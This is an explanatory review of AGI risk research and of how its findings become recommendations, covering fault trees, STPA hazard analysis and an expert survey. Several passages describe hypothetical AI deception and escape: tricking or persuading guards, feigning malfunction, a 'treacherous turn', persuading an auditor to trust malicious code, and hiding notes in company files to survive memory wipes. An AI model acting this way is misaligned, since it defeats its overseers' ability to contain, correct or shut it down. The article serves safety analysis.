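# Recommendations from AGI risk research: what they ask of developers and regulators, and how far they are followed

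## What AGI risk research recommends, and to whom

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Research on AGI risk covers how such a system could do serious harm and how to make that harm less likely or less severe. Philosophers, computer scientists, economists, lawyers and safety engineers have contributed, and for most of the field's history they wrote about systems that nobody had built. They have advised developers to keep the system in a sealed environment or teach it human values, and governments to regulate research or negotiate a treaty. A fair amount of their advice is not addressed to anyone in particular.

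Most of the harms described in AGI risk research involve little malice. *To protect us from the risks of advanced artificial intelligence* (Salmon, Hancock and Carden, 2019) imagines an AGI assigned to prevent HIV that kills everyone who carries the virus, and an environmental AGI that slows climate change by removing the people and technologies that cause it. Each system reaches its goal by means its owners never thought to forbid. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) sets out the reasoning behind such scenarios. Resources and survival help with nearly any goal, so a capable system will tend to gather resources and protect itself. Human values are hard to write down precisely, so even a system designed to behave ethically may act against them. People could also lose the power to correct the mistake, either gradually, as they hand more decisions to machines they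 can no longer easily replace, or abruptly, if AGIs quickly become far more numerous or more intelligent.

### The terms

Definitions of AGI vary, which matters when someone claims that AGI exists. Sotala and Yampolskiy required performance at or above the human level in a wide variety of domains, including novel ones. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, is more exact and requires an AGI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It tests AI systems with the kinds of test battery that psychologists use on people and scores them from 0% to 100%, with 100% counting as AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the systems scored in 2025 fell short because the standard requires parity across the whole range of abilities, and those systems had wide knowledge but were poor at storing long-term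 memories. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the comparison with people, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, and favours measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks.

In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that for him personally "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither named a definition, a test or a threshold. Naming a test might not have settled the question, because a score can depend on the software used to run the test. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system must work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved the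 model's reasoning from one request to the next. The term "AGI" started out in technical papers, and Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that "its meaning has slipped".

A rule that applied only to "AGI" would therefore lead to disputes over whether any system qualified. Most current guidance avoids this problem by addressing frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The older research uses the term AGI throughout, but much of its advice also applies to frontier models, since a company can isolate a powerful model or submit it to outside review whatever the model is called.

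A risk control is any technical, organisational or legal measure meant to make a harm less likely or less severe. A recommendation is a statement that a named kind of actor should adopt a risk control. Suppose researchers find that an AI system in a sealed environment could talk its operators into letting it out. Restricting the system to short answers in a fixed format would be a control. "Developers should restrict the system to short answers" would be a recommendation, and it would not be binding. Uptake is the extent to which a developer includes the recommendation in its written rules and its staff follow it in practice. A company can easily have the rule without the practice. Much research reports findings without making recommendations. For example, the International AI Safety Report, a large synthesis of the scientific evidence by independent experts, makes no specific policy recommendations,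 according to *International AI safety report 2026* by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

Recommendations also apply to different stages of a system's life. Design covers what goes into the system, such as its goals and the limits on what it can do. Implementation covers testing and release. Management covers how a company and the authorities above it run and supervise the system and the people who build it.

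### The 2021 review

*The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (McLean, Read and colleagues, 2021) is a systematic review of the early peer-reviewed literature. It examined which risks that literature had identified, and also recorded the controls each article proposed. The team stated its search terms and selection rules so that others could repeat the review. Most of its members worked in a University of the Sunshine Coast research centre that studies how people and technology work together and how accidents happen.

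They searched three databases on 26 August 2020, combining terms such as "artificial general intelligence", "strong AI" and "technological singularity" with words such as "risk", "safety" and "threat". Scopus returned 61 records, Web of Science 58 and the ACM's database 17. Removing 39 duplicates from these 136 records left 97. The team rejected 80 based on their titles and abstracts, read the remaining 17 in full and dropped six more. They found another 18 candidates in the bibliographies of the 11 articles left, and five of these qualified, so the review covers 16 articles.

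That number is small partly because the team accepted only journal articles in English and excluded books, conference papers and preprints. Computer scientists customarily publish new work at conferences, as McLean and colleagues acknowledge, so these rules shut out much of the technical side of the field. The review is a fair record of what had reached the journals by mid-2020, but a poor guide to everything researchers had proposed by then.

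From the 16 articles the team drew six categories of risk:

- An AGI removes itself from the control of its owners or managers, during development or afterwards.
- People give an AGI unsafe goals, or the system develops them as it improves itself.
- Developers build an unsafe AGI, typically because they are racing to be first.
- An AGI has poor ethics, morals and values, or cannot reason morally at all.
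- Existing risk management and law prove inadequate to manage an AGI.
- An AGI threatens humanity as a whole, through extinction or mass suffering.

The six categories mix causes with outcomes. An AGI with bad goals that escapes its owners because the law was inadequate, and then kills everyone, would belong in at least four of them. *The Risks Associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), a post in the MIT AI Risk Repository's series on frameworks for classifying AI risk, nevertheless presents the six categories as one such framework.

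Eight of the 16 articles were philosophical discussions that argued from existing theories and concepts. Five built models, ranging from fault trees to an economic model of a contest in which every competitor pays but only the winner receives the prize. One surveyed people's perceptions of AGI in various professions, in vehicles and in homes. The last two assessed how well existing institutions could deal with AGI. Bradley (2020) examined ISO 31000:2018, the global standard for risk management, and judged that its procedures for identifying risks and estimating their likelihood and consequences had critical shortcomings. Nindler (2019) examined the United Nations and concluded that its legal and institutional powers needed strengthening.

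The proposed controls range from technical confinement to international regulation. Armstrong and colleagues (2012) proposed an "Oracle AI", a confined system that can answer questions but cannot act, and Yampolskiy (2012) listed countermeasures against escape, including ways to stop the system manipulating its guards. Barrett and Baum (2017) suggested boards to review the risks of research on superintelligent AI, much as ethics boards review medical trials. Naudé and Dimitri (2020) proposed making the race between developers less intense by taxing an AGI and by arranging something like a second prize, so that coming first would matter less. Nindler went furthest, proposing an international treaty to regulate AI research and development, international oversight, an enforcement agency and, as a last resort, force.

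Only some of this research gives anyone a clear action to take. Developers would clearly handle confinement, and states the treaty. The review's summary does not make clear who would convene Barrett and Baum's boards or what would happen if a board said no. Pueyo (2018) recommended that the economy stop pursuing growth, which is a large demand to make of anyone. Miller (2019) argued that humanity should be more optimistic about its survival if two particular existential threats are both real than if only one is. That may be true, but it gives developers and regulators nothing to implement. Some of the advice also conflicts. Torres (2019) urged developers to cooperate and not to cut safety corners to finish first. Goertzel and Pitt (2014) wanted the early stages of self-improvement to go slowly, with plenty of human involvement, but they also wanted advanced AGI sooner rather than later.

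### Two ways to sort the controls

McLean and colleagues sorted these proposals using Sotala and Yampolskiy's three categories of responses to AGI risk: societal proposals, external constraints and internal constraints.

The societal proposals that Sotala and Yampolskiy catalogue include doing nothing about AGI, regulating research, enhancing human abilities, and giving up the technology. They supported regulation but admitted that its best form was unclear and that an arms race could defeat it. They dismissed giving up AGI because they knew of no comparable general, multi-use technology that humanity had permanently abandoned.

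External constraints are restrictions that people impose on the system from outside, mainly confinement. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought these were worth having as a first line of defence with systems of limited intelligence, but expected them to fail against a truly superintelligent one. They also worried that a team using a basic confinement procedure might feel it had done its duty.

Internal constraints are part of the system's own design. Sotala and Yampolskiy rated value learning as the most reliable proposal, if anyone could make it work. In value learning, the system infers what people want instead of following a fixed list of rules. They also wanted formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a system keeps its goals when it modifies itself. They thought only proof could give high confidence in a system's safety, but conceded that it might be impossible.

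The line between internal and external constraints is not firm. Sotala and Yampolskiy count the Oracle AI as an internal constraint because its design limits it to answering questions, yet the version in the 2021 review is also confined, which is an external constraint. A more serious problem is that the scheme sorts measures by where they act on the system, which only partly shows who must carry them out. Developers would have to carry out both confinement and value learning, and some might not. Sotala and Yampolskiy recognized this problem, writing that confinement helps a cautious team but does not prevent other teams from building unsafe systems, and that it would solve the general problem only if every successful project adopted it.

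The Sunshine Coast group's own scheme deals with this better. Salmon and colleagues proposed it in 2019, two years before the review, and UniSC's *Managing the risks posed by Artificial General Intelligence* repeats it in nearly the same words. The group distinguishes:

- controls on developers, to ensure that the people who design and build an AGI make a safe one;
- controls in the system, such as common sense, morals, operating procedures and rules for making decisions;
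- controls in the system's surroundings, such as regulation, codes of practice, monitoring, maintenance and infrastructure.

Under this scheme, the developer itself needs controlling, and a regulator can see which measures are its responsibility. The scheme comes from human factors and ergonomics, the discipline that studies how people, machines and organisations work together. Its practitioners are used to the idea that accidents have causes well beyond the machine. Salmon and colleagues also described an accompanying procedure. Analysts model the existing controls in a setting, model how an AGI would probably behave under them, look for gaps, design new controls to fill them, and run the model again to see whether the risks have gone. The Australian Research Council funded a three-year project at the university to design and test controls of all three kinds.

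Whichever scheme is used, the measures depend on each other, but the literature had mostly studied them separately. Only one of the 16 articles in the review, by Barrett and Baum, analyzed societal, external and internal measures together.

### Why the review found the research wanting

McLean and colleagues did not think that this body of work could yet guide the design, implementation and management of AGI. Their most damaging complaint was that it was too vague. Formal methods of risk assessment need at least some description of a system's tasks and goals, and the best also need to include the setting in which it works. Only three of the 16 articles specified what their AGI was for, and one of those described it only as malicious. The rest discussed a generic AGI. An analyst cannot forecast a system's risks without knowing its purpose, and it is hard to see how a developer could act on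 such a forecast.

McLean and colleagues also found no research on the use of AGI in defence or healthcare, although a 2017 survey by Baum had counted 45 active AGI projects, nine of them with military connections. They found little formal modelling and no agreed vocabulary. Papers used "strong AI", "artificial superintelligence" and several other terms for machines at or above the human level, and the team suggested that experts settle the terminology through structured rounds of consultation. They also thought there was too little peer-reviewed work. Fewer than a third of the 314 sources cited in Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey were articles in peer-reviewed journals. Because public bodies rely on peer-reviewed evidence, McLean and colleagues feared that policymakers would not take the risks seriously.

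The complaint about quantity carries less weight because the team's own rules excluded so much, but the complaint about vagueness holds, at least for the articles they read. The remedy they proposed was to borrow methods of risk analysis from safety science, their own field. To their credit, they went on to try it. McLean, King and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting Emergent Risks in Advanced AI systems*, analysed an AGI that manages a road transport system. Salmon, Baber and colleagues, in *When tomorrow comes*, did the same for an uncrewed combat aircraft and found five kinds of risk. They judged that existing defence procedures could handle most of the cases in which the aircraft merely performs badly. Conventional safety management had never dealt with the risks that arise from misaligned goals or from superintelligence.

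A statement like that is useful to a defence ministry in a way that a general warning about AGI is not. The recommendations were less specific than the findings, and again called for work on controls on developers, in the AGI itself and in the wider system. Salmon and colleagues (2023), in *Managing the risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, saw little evidence that human factors research was influencing AGI development programmes.

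### The forms that guidance takes

Writing in *Science* in 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their budgets to assessing and reducing risks, and on governments to enforce standards against misuse, according to Scimex's *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?*. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, asked 92 experts what AGI developers should do. The 51 who replied agreed, on average, with each of the 50 practices it put to them.

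Companies are still not obliged to follow a recommendation just because experts agree on it. For that, it has to be written into a safety framework, a technical standard, a public pledge or a law. A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its models. These four forms differ considerably in who writes them and in what a developer risks by ignoring them.

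| Form | Who writes it | What happens if a developer ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Research list, such as the controls that McLean and colleagues collected | Academic researchers | Usually nothing |
| Expert consensus, such as the GovAI survey | Specialists from companies, universities and civil society | No penalty, though the developer may find the omission harder to defend |
| Company safety framework | The developer itself | Criticism from staff, investors or the public; the company can also rewrite the framework |
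| Standard, such as ISO 31000 | A standards body | No penalty in itself, unless a contract or a law requires compliance |
| Pledge | Companies, often at a government's invitation | Damage to reputation, but no legal penalty in itself |
| Law | Legislatures, with regulators filling in the detail | Fines, orders or other penalties, if an authority enforces it |

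## How a risk finding becomes a recommendation

A finding about risk describes how something could go wrong. Turning it into a recommendation requires an argument for why a particular actor should adopt a particular control. AGI risk researchers have used three methods to make this argument. Risk modelling breaks a catastrophe down into the events that would have to happen first. Hazard analysis examines a working system, including its staff and managers, for decisions and commands that could lead to harm. Expert judgement means asking people who know the field what they think developers should do.

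### Risk modelling

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways a particular disaster could happen. The analyst writes the disaster at the top, puts the events that could directly cause it underneath, then does the same for each of those events. Logic gates join the layers. An AND gate means the upper event happens only if all the lower ones do, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough. Analysts have drawn fault trees for nuclear power plants, homeland security and nuclear war.

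Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew one for artificial superintelligence, by which they meant AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. The paper is a preprint of the 2017 article that McLean and colleagues reviewed. In its scenario, people build a "seed" AI that can improve itself. A run of improvements, called a takeoff, produces a superintelligence with enough of an advantage to dominate the world, and the superintelligence uses that advantage to cause a global catastrophe. Six conditions must all hold:

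- a takeoff to superintelligence is possible;
- someone builds a seed AI;
- containment fails;
- human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail;
- the AI does not make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely.

Removing any one of these conditions prevents the catastrophe, so a control could target any of them. Barrett and Baum connected the tree to possible controls with influence diagrams, which add boxes for decisions and arrows from each decision to the events it could affect. They considered five controls. Review boards could stop people from building an unsafe seed AI. Encouraging safety research could make safe goals more likely. Confining a superintelligence, or having other AIs police it, could keep it from gaining its advantage. Enhancing human abilities, for instance by connecting brains to computers, could help people keep up with a slow takeoff but not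 a fast one.

Barrett and Baum describe the review boards in more detail than the 2021 review does. A board could disallow a project, steer money towards safer ones or set guidelines for publication. They compare it to the system at the US Department of Health and Human Services for reviewing risky biomedical research, which helps the department decide whether to fund a project and what safety procedures to require. They acknowledge that a board may misjudge a project, that a national board may have no say over research in other countries, and that developers may keep a project secret.

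The tree includes no probabilities, because many of the quantities were highly uncertain and estimating them rigorously would have taken much more research. It therefore shows where a control could act but not how much good it would do. An example with invented figures shows what probabilities would add.

Suppose that the probability of a takeoff is 0.5, that an AI which has taken off has unsafe goals with probability 0.2, and that containment fails with probability 0.4. Catastrophe requires all three. If the events are independent, meaning that none of them makes another more or less likely, the analyst can simply multiply:

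0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.04

The risk is 4%. But independence is a poor assumption here. Any AI might get out by accident, say because someone misconfigured a network. An AI with unsafe goals may also be trying to get out. Barrett and Baum, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, mention that a superintelligence might trick or persuade the people guarding it, use a channel to the outside world that its designers had overlooked, or pretend to malfunction so that someone disables the containment. Suppose that an AI with unsafe goals defeats containment 80% of the time. The calculation should use that figure, because only AIs with unsafe goals cause the catastrophe:

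0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08

The risk has doubled, yet the overall rate of containment failure could still be 0.4. For example, out of 100 AIs that have taken off, 20 might have unsafe goals, and 16 of those might escape. If 24 of the other 80 escape by accident, 40 of the 100 have escaped. Someone who knew only the overall rate would not know that the risk had doubled.

Suppose that a developer can adopt only one of two controls. The first, stricter network rules, prevents 20 of the 24 accidental escapes and lowers the overall rate of containment failure from 0.4 to 0.2, but does not hinder an AI that is trying to escape. The second, research on goals, lowers the probability of unsafe goals from 0.2 to 0.12.

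| Control (all figures invented) | Risk if the events are independent | Risk if AIs with unsafe goals escape 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Network rules | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Research on goals | 0.024 | 0.048 |

The network rules would not reduce the risk, so the developer should pay for the research instead. An analyst who assumed independence would recommend the rules, wrongly estimating that they halve the risk.

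The ranking depends on how well the network rules work against an AI with unsafe goals, which a developer cannot learn by testing the rules on well-behaved AIs. The rise from 0.04 to 0.08 does not reverse the ranking by itself. If the rules had halved every kind of escape, including deliberate ones, they would have cut the risk from 0.08 to 0.04 and still ranked above the research.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2020), with which Barrett and Baum were affiliated, says this kind of analysis is meant to find the options that reduce the risk most for the money spent. By that standard, the network rules would not be worth funding however little they cost, at least as a defence against this catastrophe.

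The recommendation also depends on a moral judgement about what counts as a catastrophe. Barrett and Baum assume, for the purposes of their paper, that humanity's loss of control to a superintelligence is not catastrophic in itself, and they acknowledge that this is contestable. Someone who disagreed would draw a shorter tree, with no conditions about goals, and the risk would be 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The network rules would halve that to 0.1, while the research would lower it only to 0.18, by reducing the number of AIs that try to escape. The network rules would then be the better choice.

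Real probabilities would be hard to agree on. McLean and colleagues note that Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel disagree about three of the six conditions: whether containment would fail, whether human attempts to make goals safe would fail, and whether an AI would make its own goals safe. An analyst who took figures from Bostrom could easily recommend different controls from one who took them from Goertzel.

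A full estimate of the value of encouraging safety research would also need 30 separate figures. Barrett and Baum distinguish three approaches to making goals safe: mathematical proof before launch, training during takeoff, and anything else. Each approach can fail in five ways, such as a mistake in the theory or a coding error, and each failure can happen before or during takeoff. Encouraging safety research could affect each of these 30 combinations differently.

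A more basic difficulty is that nobody knows the structure of part of the tree. Barrett and Baum list four kinds of measure that developers could build into a seed AI: safe goals, goals that stay the same as the AI improves itself, openness to human training during takeoff, and a catch-all for anything else. They did not know whether one would be enough or all four were needed, so they labelled the gate "AND/OR?". Suppose that each measure has an independent 30% chance of failing, another invented figure. If one working measure is enough, the AI is unsafe only when all four fail, which has a probability of 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. If all four are needed, the AI is unsafe when at least one fails, which has a probability of 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. The choice of gate affects the result far more than whether the true failure rate is 25% or 35%.

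Barrett and Baum sensibly took this ambiguity as a reason to find out which combination of measures an AI needs, a recommendation that a research funder can use. They did not point out a similar ambiguity in their account of containment. They write that containment fails if the limits on takeoff fail *or* if the superintelligence escapes, but then restate this as a takeoff *and* an uncontained superintelligence.

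The conditions also affect each other through timing. An earlier seed AI would run on slower hardware, so its takeoff might be slower and easier to contain, but its developers would have had less time to make it safe. Advice to delay could make the AI's goals safer but its takeoff harder to contain. Goertzel and Pitt wanted both slow self-improvement and an early AGI, which seems less inconsistent given that they thought an early start would make a slow takeoff more likely.

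### Hazard analysis of whole systems

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) begins by identifying who controls what. Leveson and Thomas set out the method in a 2018 handbook, and engineers use it in aviation, rail, the car industry and defence. Its premise is that harm results from inadequate control, which can occur even when every component works as intended, so an analyst who looks only for broken parts will miss such cases.

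Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, tried the method on an imagined AI company whose researchers use an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out tasks, to write code and run experiments. Nobody knows whether the agent is trustworthy. The analysis has four stages:

1. The analyst lists losses, which are outcomes that the people concerned find unacceptable, and hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. One loss is the theft of the company's intellectual property. A corresponding hazard is that the agent sends sensitive data to outsiders. Turning the hazard around gives a constraint: the agent must not do this.
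2. The analyst draws a diagram of the people, teams, programs and AI systems that give commands, what they command, and what feedback they receive.
3. The analyst takes each command in turn and asks whether it could cause a hazard if nobody gives it, if someone gives it wrongly, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasts too long or not long enough. The safeguards team can shut the agent down, for example, and one unsafe possibility is that it does so too late.
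4. The analyst works out how that could happen. In one of Mylius's scenarios, the security staff lack the authority to insist on a shutdown when research managers resist, and the managers resist because the company wants fast progress.

The resulting requirement is that the company give its security staff the power to shut down the agent over the objections of research managers. In a fault tree like Barrett and Baum's, the only obvious place for this problem would be somewhere beneath "containment fails". The problem shows up in STPA because the diagram includes managers as well as machines.

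Other scenarios combine human and technical causes. The agent might persuade a human auditor that malicious code is trustworthy, which is possible only if it can communicate with the auditor and the auditor can be persuaded. A routine that wipes the agent's memory might contain a bug, and the company might have no way to check that the wipe worked. Mylius records the hazards that each unsafe command could cause, so a company can trace any requirement back to the harm it is meant to prevent. If a command is unsafe only when the agent has a certain ability, the company also learns that it should test for that ability.

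Mylius compared the STPA's results with a published sketch of a safety case for the same imagined agent. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The STPA identified several causes that the safety case would need to address. The comparison was an easy test for the STPA because the sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, and Mylius does not claim that other systematic methods would have missed them.

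The best evidence on how much work STPA takes comes from Google, where two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying it to the reliability of a service. They found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That is an impressive result for that amount of work, though the pilot concerned ordinary software reliability, not an AI that might be working against its operators.

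When Mylius wrote, developers' safety frameworks listed workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting as ways to identify hazards but described no systematic method. Mylius recommended that companies publish whatever method they use, and that those without a structured one try STPA on a single threat, with one or two people doing the work. Someone who already works in system safety could learn STPA in a few weeks. They would interview colleagues who know the system, draw the diagram, list the unsafe commands and their causes, and compare the result with the hazards the company already knew. The company would then record the cost and decide whether to continue. This advice is modest, and much more specific than most of the recommendations McLean and colleagues found in the journals.

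STPA has two main weaknesses as a source of advice. First, the analyst can only ask about commands that appear in the diagram. Mylius left out everything that happens before deployment and, to keep the demonstration short, followed only one of six losses and one of 18 hazards. A real analysis would be much larger, and some of its readers would need to be able to spot what it omitted.

Second, the method is qualitative, so it can produce a long list of requirements without any probabilities to rank them by. Mylius replies, correctly, that data on frontier AI risk are sparse and that quantitative methods can break down when an event has no precedent. But a company with 200 requirements and a budget for 20 still has to choose. Mylius suggests starting from the losses that worry people most, which ranks the requirements by severity but takes little account of likelihood.

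### An aircraft that does not exist

Mylius based the analysis on a kind of agent that companies were beginning to use. The Sunshine Coast group studied an uncrewed combat aircraft run by an AGI, but had no such system to examine. Their conference paper, *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it* (Salmon, McLean and colleagues, 2022), presented early findings, and they published the full study in 2024.

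Salmon and colleagues first imagined the system in enough detail to model it, then used two methods to examine how it could fail. Work Domain Analysis maps a system's purposes, its functions and the physical things that carry them out. In the "Broken Nodes" version, the analyst supposes that one item on the map fails and works out the consequences. Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST) maps a system's tasks, the people and machines that perform them, and the information that passes between them. In the "Broken Links" version, the analyst supposes that a connection is cut, so that a piece of information never arrives, and works out the consequences.

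The team sorted the resulting risks into five categories:

- sub-optimal performance, in which the aircraft does its job badly;
- goal alignment, in which the AGI's goals differ from those of the people it serves;
- superintelligence;
- over-control;
- enfeeblement, a term that usually refers to people losing the ability to manage without the machine.

Existing defence procedures cover most of the performance risks, but the team wanted work on controls for the other four categories: goal alignment, superintelligence, over-control and enfeeblement. Only goal alignment and superintelligence are new to safety management, but over-control and enfeeblement evidently lack adequate controls too.

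The findings depend on how accurately the team imagined an aircraft that nobody has built. If a real AGI changed how the aircraft worked, the map would be out of date, and the list of risks might be too.

### When the system works against its controls

Both STPA and the Sunshine Coast methods depend on people being able to imagine what might go wrong. Bradley argued in 2020 that people cannot do this with a superintelligence, and that each step of ISO 31000's risk assessment would therefore fail.

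Identification would fail because nobody has data on what a superintelligence would do. For unfamiliar risks, risk managers usually start with a generic list and refine it. For an AI attack, the list might include gaining access to a network, spreading through it and seizing resources. Bradley thought this was how a human attacker would behave, and that a superintelligence would probably do something subtler.

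Estimates of likelihood would fail for a similar reason. Superintelligence has no historical record to estimate from, as even asteroid strikes do. The nuclear industry plans for some accidents that have never happened by breaking a known type of accident into parts and estimating how often each part fails. Bradley argued that this would not help with a superintelligence, because the type of accident is unknown. ISO 31000 recommends combining several techniques when uncertainty is high, but Bradley objected that they would all share the same flawed assumptions.

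The deepest problem in Bradley's account is that a superintelligence, unlike a flood, could study the controls and respond to them, as a professional criminal does with an alarm system. An AI might realise that its release depends on good behaviour, behave well until its operators release it, and then pursue its own aims. Bostrom called this the "treacherous turn", and if it happened, a perfect record in testing would be no evidence of safety.

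Bradley's alternative comes from security work, where some practitioners focus on the criminal's intentions instead of listing possible crimes. McLean and colleagues summarise the advice as moving to data-driven models that measure and manage an AI's intent. In practice, sensors the AI cannot reach would track its power use, processor load and clock speed. A separate AI would look for abnormal readings and alert a human, who could redirect the system, restrict it or switch it off.

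This proposal is weaker than the criticism behind it. Bradley accepts that a treacherous turn might leave no evidence, but then assumes it will leave some, because otherwise nobody could build a tool to detect it. An AI clever enough to deceive its testers would not obviously give itself away by using too much electricity. Bradley also concedes that operators might have no safe way to restart a system that had misbehaved. Finally, Bradley only infers that AI developers rely on ISO 31000, reasoning that AI projects are IT projects and that IT projects generally follow management methods that resemble the standard.

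The criticism also applies to fault trees, since they break an accident into parts. Barrett and Baum had considered a similar objection and replied that superintelligence risk still consists of events and conditions involving people and the technologies they develop, and that analysts have long experience with those. This seems right for part of their tree. Whether a company builds a seed AI or obeys a review board is a fairly familiar kind of question about human behaviour. But Bradley had in mind questions like how an AI might get past its containment, and that question is why 0.4 was the wrong number to use in the invented example.

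STPA can account for some deception. In one of Mylius's scenarios, the agent hides notes to itself in the company's files so that it can recover information after a memory wipe. An analyst can turn that scenario into a requirement to check the files. But Mylius had to think of the trick first, and Bradley worries about tricks that nobody anticipates.

### Expert judgement

Surveying experts requires no modelling. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports the GovAI survey, which ran from 26 April to 8 May 2023, soon after the release of GPT-4 and the first version of Anthropic's Claude. The survey is now dated, but it shows clearly what a survey can contribute to a recommendation.

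Its 50 statements concerned "AGI labs", meaning companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which said they were trying to build AGI, and others doing similar research. The team drew the statements from what the labs already did or planned to do, proposals in the literature and discussions with colleagues. Respondents rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), or answered "I don't know". Thirty statements were compulsory and 20 optional. The response rate was 55.4%. The median respondent took 11 minutes, or roughly 15 seconds a statement.

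The mean rating was 1.39, and on average 85.2% of respondents agreed with a statement while 4.6% disagreed. The abstract singles out five practices that 98% supported:

- assessing a model's risks before deployment;
- testing it for dangerous capabilities;
- having outsiders audit it;
- restricting how people can use it;
- red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses.

The results section lists two more practices with 98% support: reviewing research for possible harms before publishing it, and monitoring how people use deployed systems.

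The least popular idea, with a mean score of 0.4, was that a lab should notify other labs before deploying a powerful model. It was the only statement without majority support, but only 13.2% opposed it. Most of those who did not support it were neutral or did not know. Respondents were also lukewarm about avoiding sudden jumps in capability (0.6) and about labs scrutinising each other (0.7).

The statement about enterprise risk management drew the most "I don't know" answers, 25.5%. One of the two examples in the question was ISO 31000, the standard Bradley worried developers relied on too much. Schuett and colleagues suspected that many of the specialists they surveyed did not know what "enterprise risk management" meant, and regretted not explaining it better.

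Overall, lab respondents agreed with the practices more than the others did, with a mean of 1.54 against 1.36 in civil society and 1.16 in academia. But they agreed less with some of the practices that would constrain a lab most. On notifying a government before deployment, lab respondents averaged 0.5, civil society 1.0 and academics 1.5. On pausing development after finding dangerous capabilities, lab respondents averaged 1.4 and everyone else 1.9. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with 25 lab respondents and 13 in each of the other two groups, the survey could have detected only large differences.

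The Unjournal (2025), which commissions public evaluations of research, asked two reviewers, one with a minor conflict of interest, to assess the survey. Both rated it highly. The main objections in The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025) were that the sample may have over-represented people who already cared about safety, and that agreement with a practice in the abstract is a poor guide to what would happen if a lab tried to implement it.

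The objection about the sample is strong because of how Schuett and colleagues chose whom to invite. They picked people with a record in AGI safety and governance, and they admit that their choices probably favoured people they knew. They suggest that later surveys include safety engineers and people from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Such engineers might have had more to say about enterprise risk management. The missing replies are a smaller problem. If 98% means 50 of the 51 respondents, support would still have been 54% (50 out of 92) even if all 41 people who did not reply had disagreed.

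The other reviewer noticed some circularity. The team took some of the statements from the labs' own practices and plans, then put them to a group in which about half worked at labs, so it is not very surprising that the group approved.

The objection about abstract agreement is a more serious problem for using the survey as a source of recommendations. It is easy to agree that labs should commission outside audits. One reviewer asked whether respondents would still want audits or red teaming if these significantly delayed a product. The survey cannot show this, because respondents never had to give up one practice to get another. It also did not collect their reasons. Two people could both strongly agree with audits when one has in mind a two-day visit and the other a six-month investigation.

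Schuett and colleagues themselves thought that the abstract wording had probably raised the level of agreement. They called this "a feature, not a bug", because others could take the practices with broad support and make them concrete. This is a reasonable defence of the survey as a starting point, but it leaves most of the work of writing a usable recommendation still to be done. When asked what was missing from the list, respondents suggested another 50 practices, only two of which came from more than one person. Much of the apparent consensus may therefore be due to everyone reacting to the same list.

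### What each method can justify

The three methods are easiest to tell apart when they address the same advice, such as advice that a developer should be ready to switch off a dangerous system.

A fault tree with credible probabilities could justify making faster shutdown a priority if it showed that a dollar spent there reduces the risk of catastrophe more than a dollar spent on research into goals. That comparison would help anyone with a limited budget, including a government, decide what to fund. Critics could challenge the result by disputing the tree's probabilities, its gates or the choice of catastrophe.

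STPA could justify a requirement on a particular part of the organisation. The analyst can say which team should be able to order a shutdown, what information it needs, and whose objections it must be able to overrule. An engineer can build to the requirement and an auditor can check it. The argument for the requirement does not depend on the probability of a takeoff, but it does depend on the accuracy of the analyst's diagram of the company.

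The survey is evidence of what specialists expect. Its statement that labs should have an emergency response plan, covering for example when to restrict access to a system or switch it off, had a mean rating of 1.6. A regulator could cite that rating against a developer that had no plan, without first settling any argument about superintelligence. But if the developer replied with a two-page document that left the decision to the head of research, the survey would give the regulator no grounds for calling it inadequate. For that, the regulator would need something like Mylius's analysis, in which research managers are the people most likely to resist a shutdown.

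## Recommendations for designing the system

Some early design proposals, such as Armstrong and colleagues' Oracle AI and Yampolskiy's countermeasures against escape, were meant to keep an AGI away from the world. Goertzel and Pitt instead wanted developers to bring one up among people. As McLean and colleagues summarise that proposal, developers would teach the system ethics through rich interaction suited to its stage of development, give it a stable hierarchy of goals, and link it tightly to the "Global Brain", roughly the combined intelligence of people and their computer networks.

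### What became of the early designs

The Oracle AI did not become the normal design. A chatbot that only answers questions resembles one, although it is hardly confined if millions of people can talk to it. Agents do not resemble one at all. AI systems can now use tools, browse the internet, write and run code, and collaborate with other agents, according to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models.

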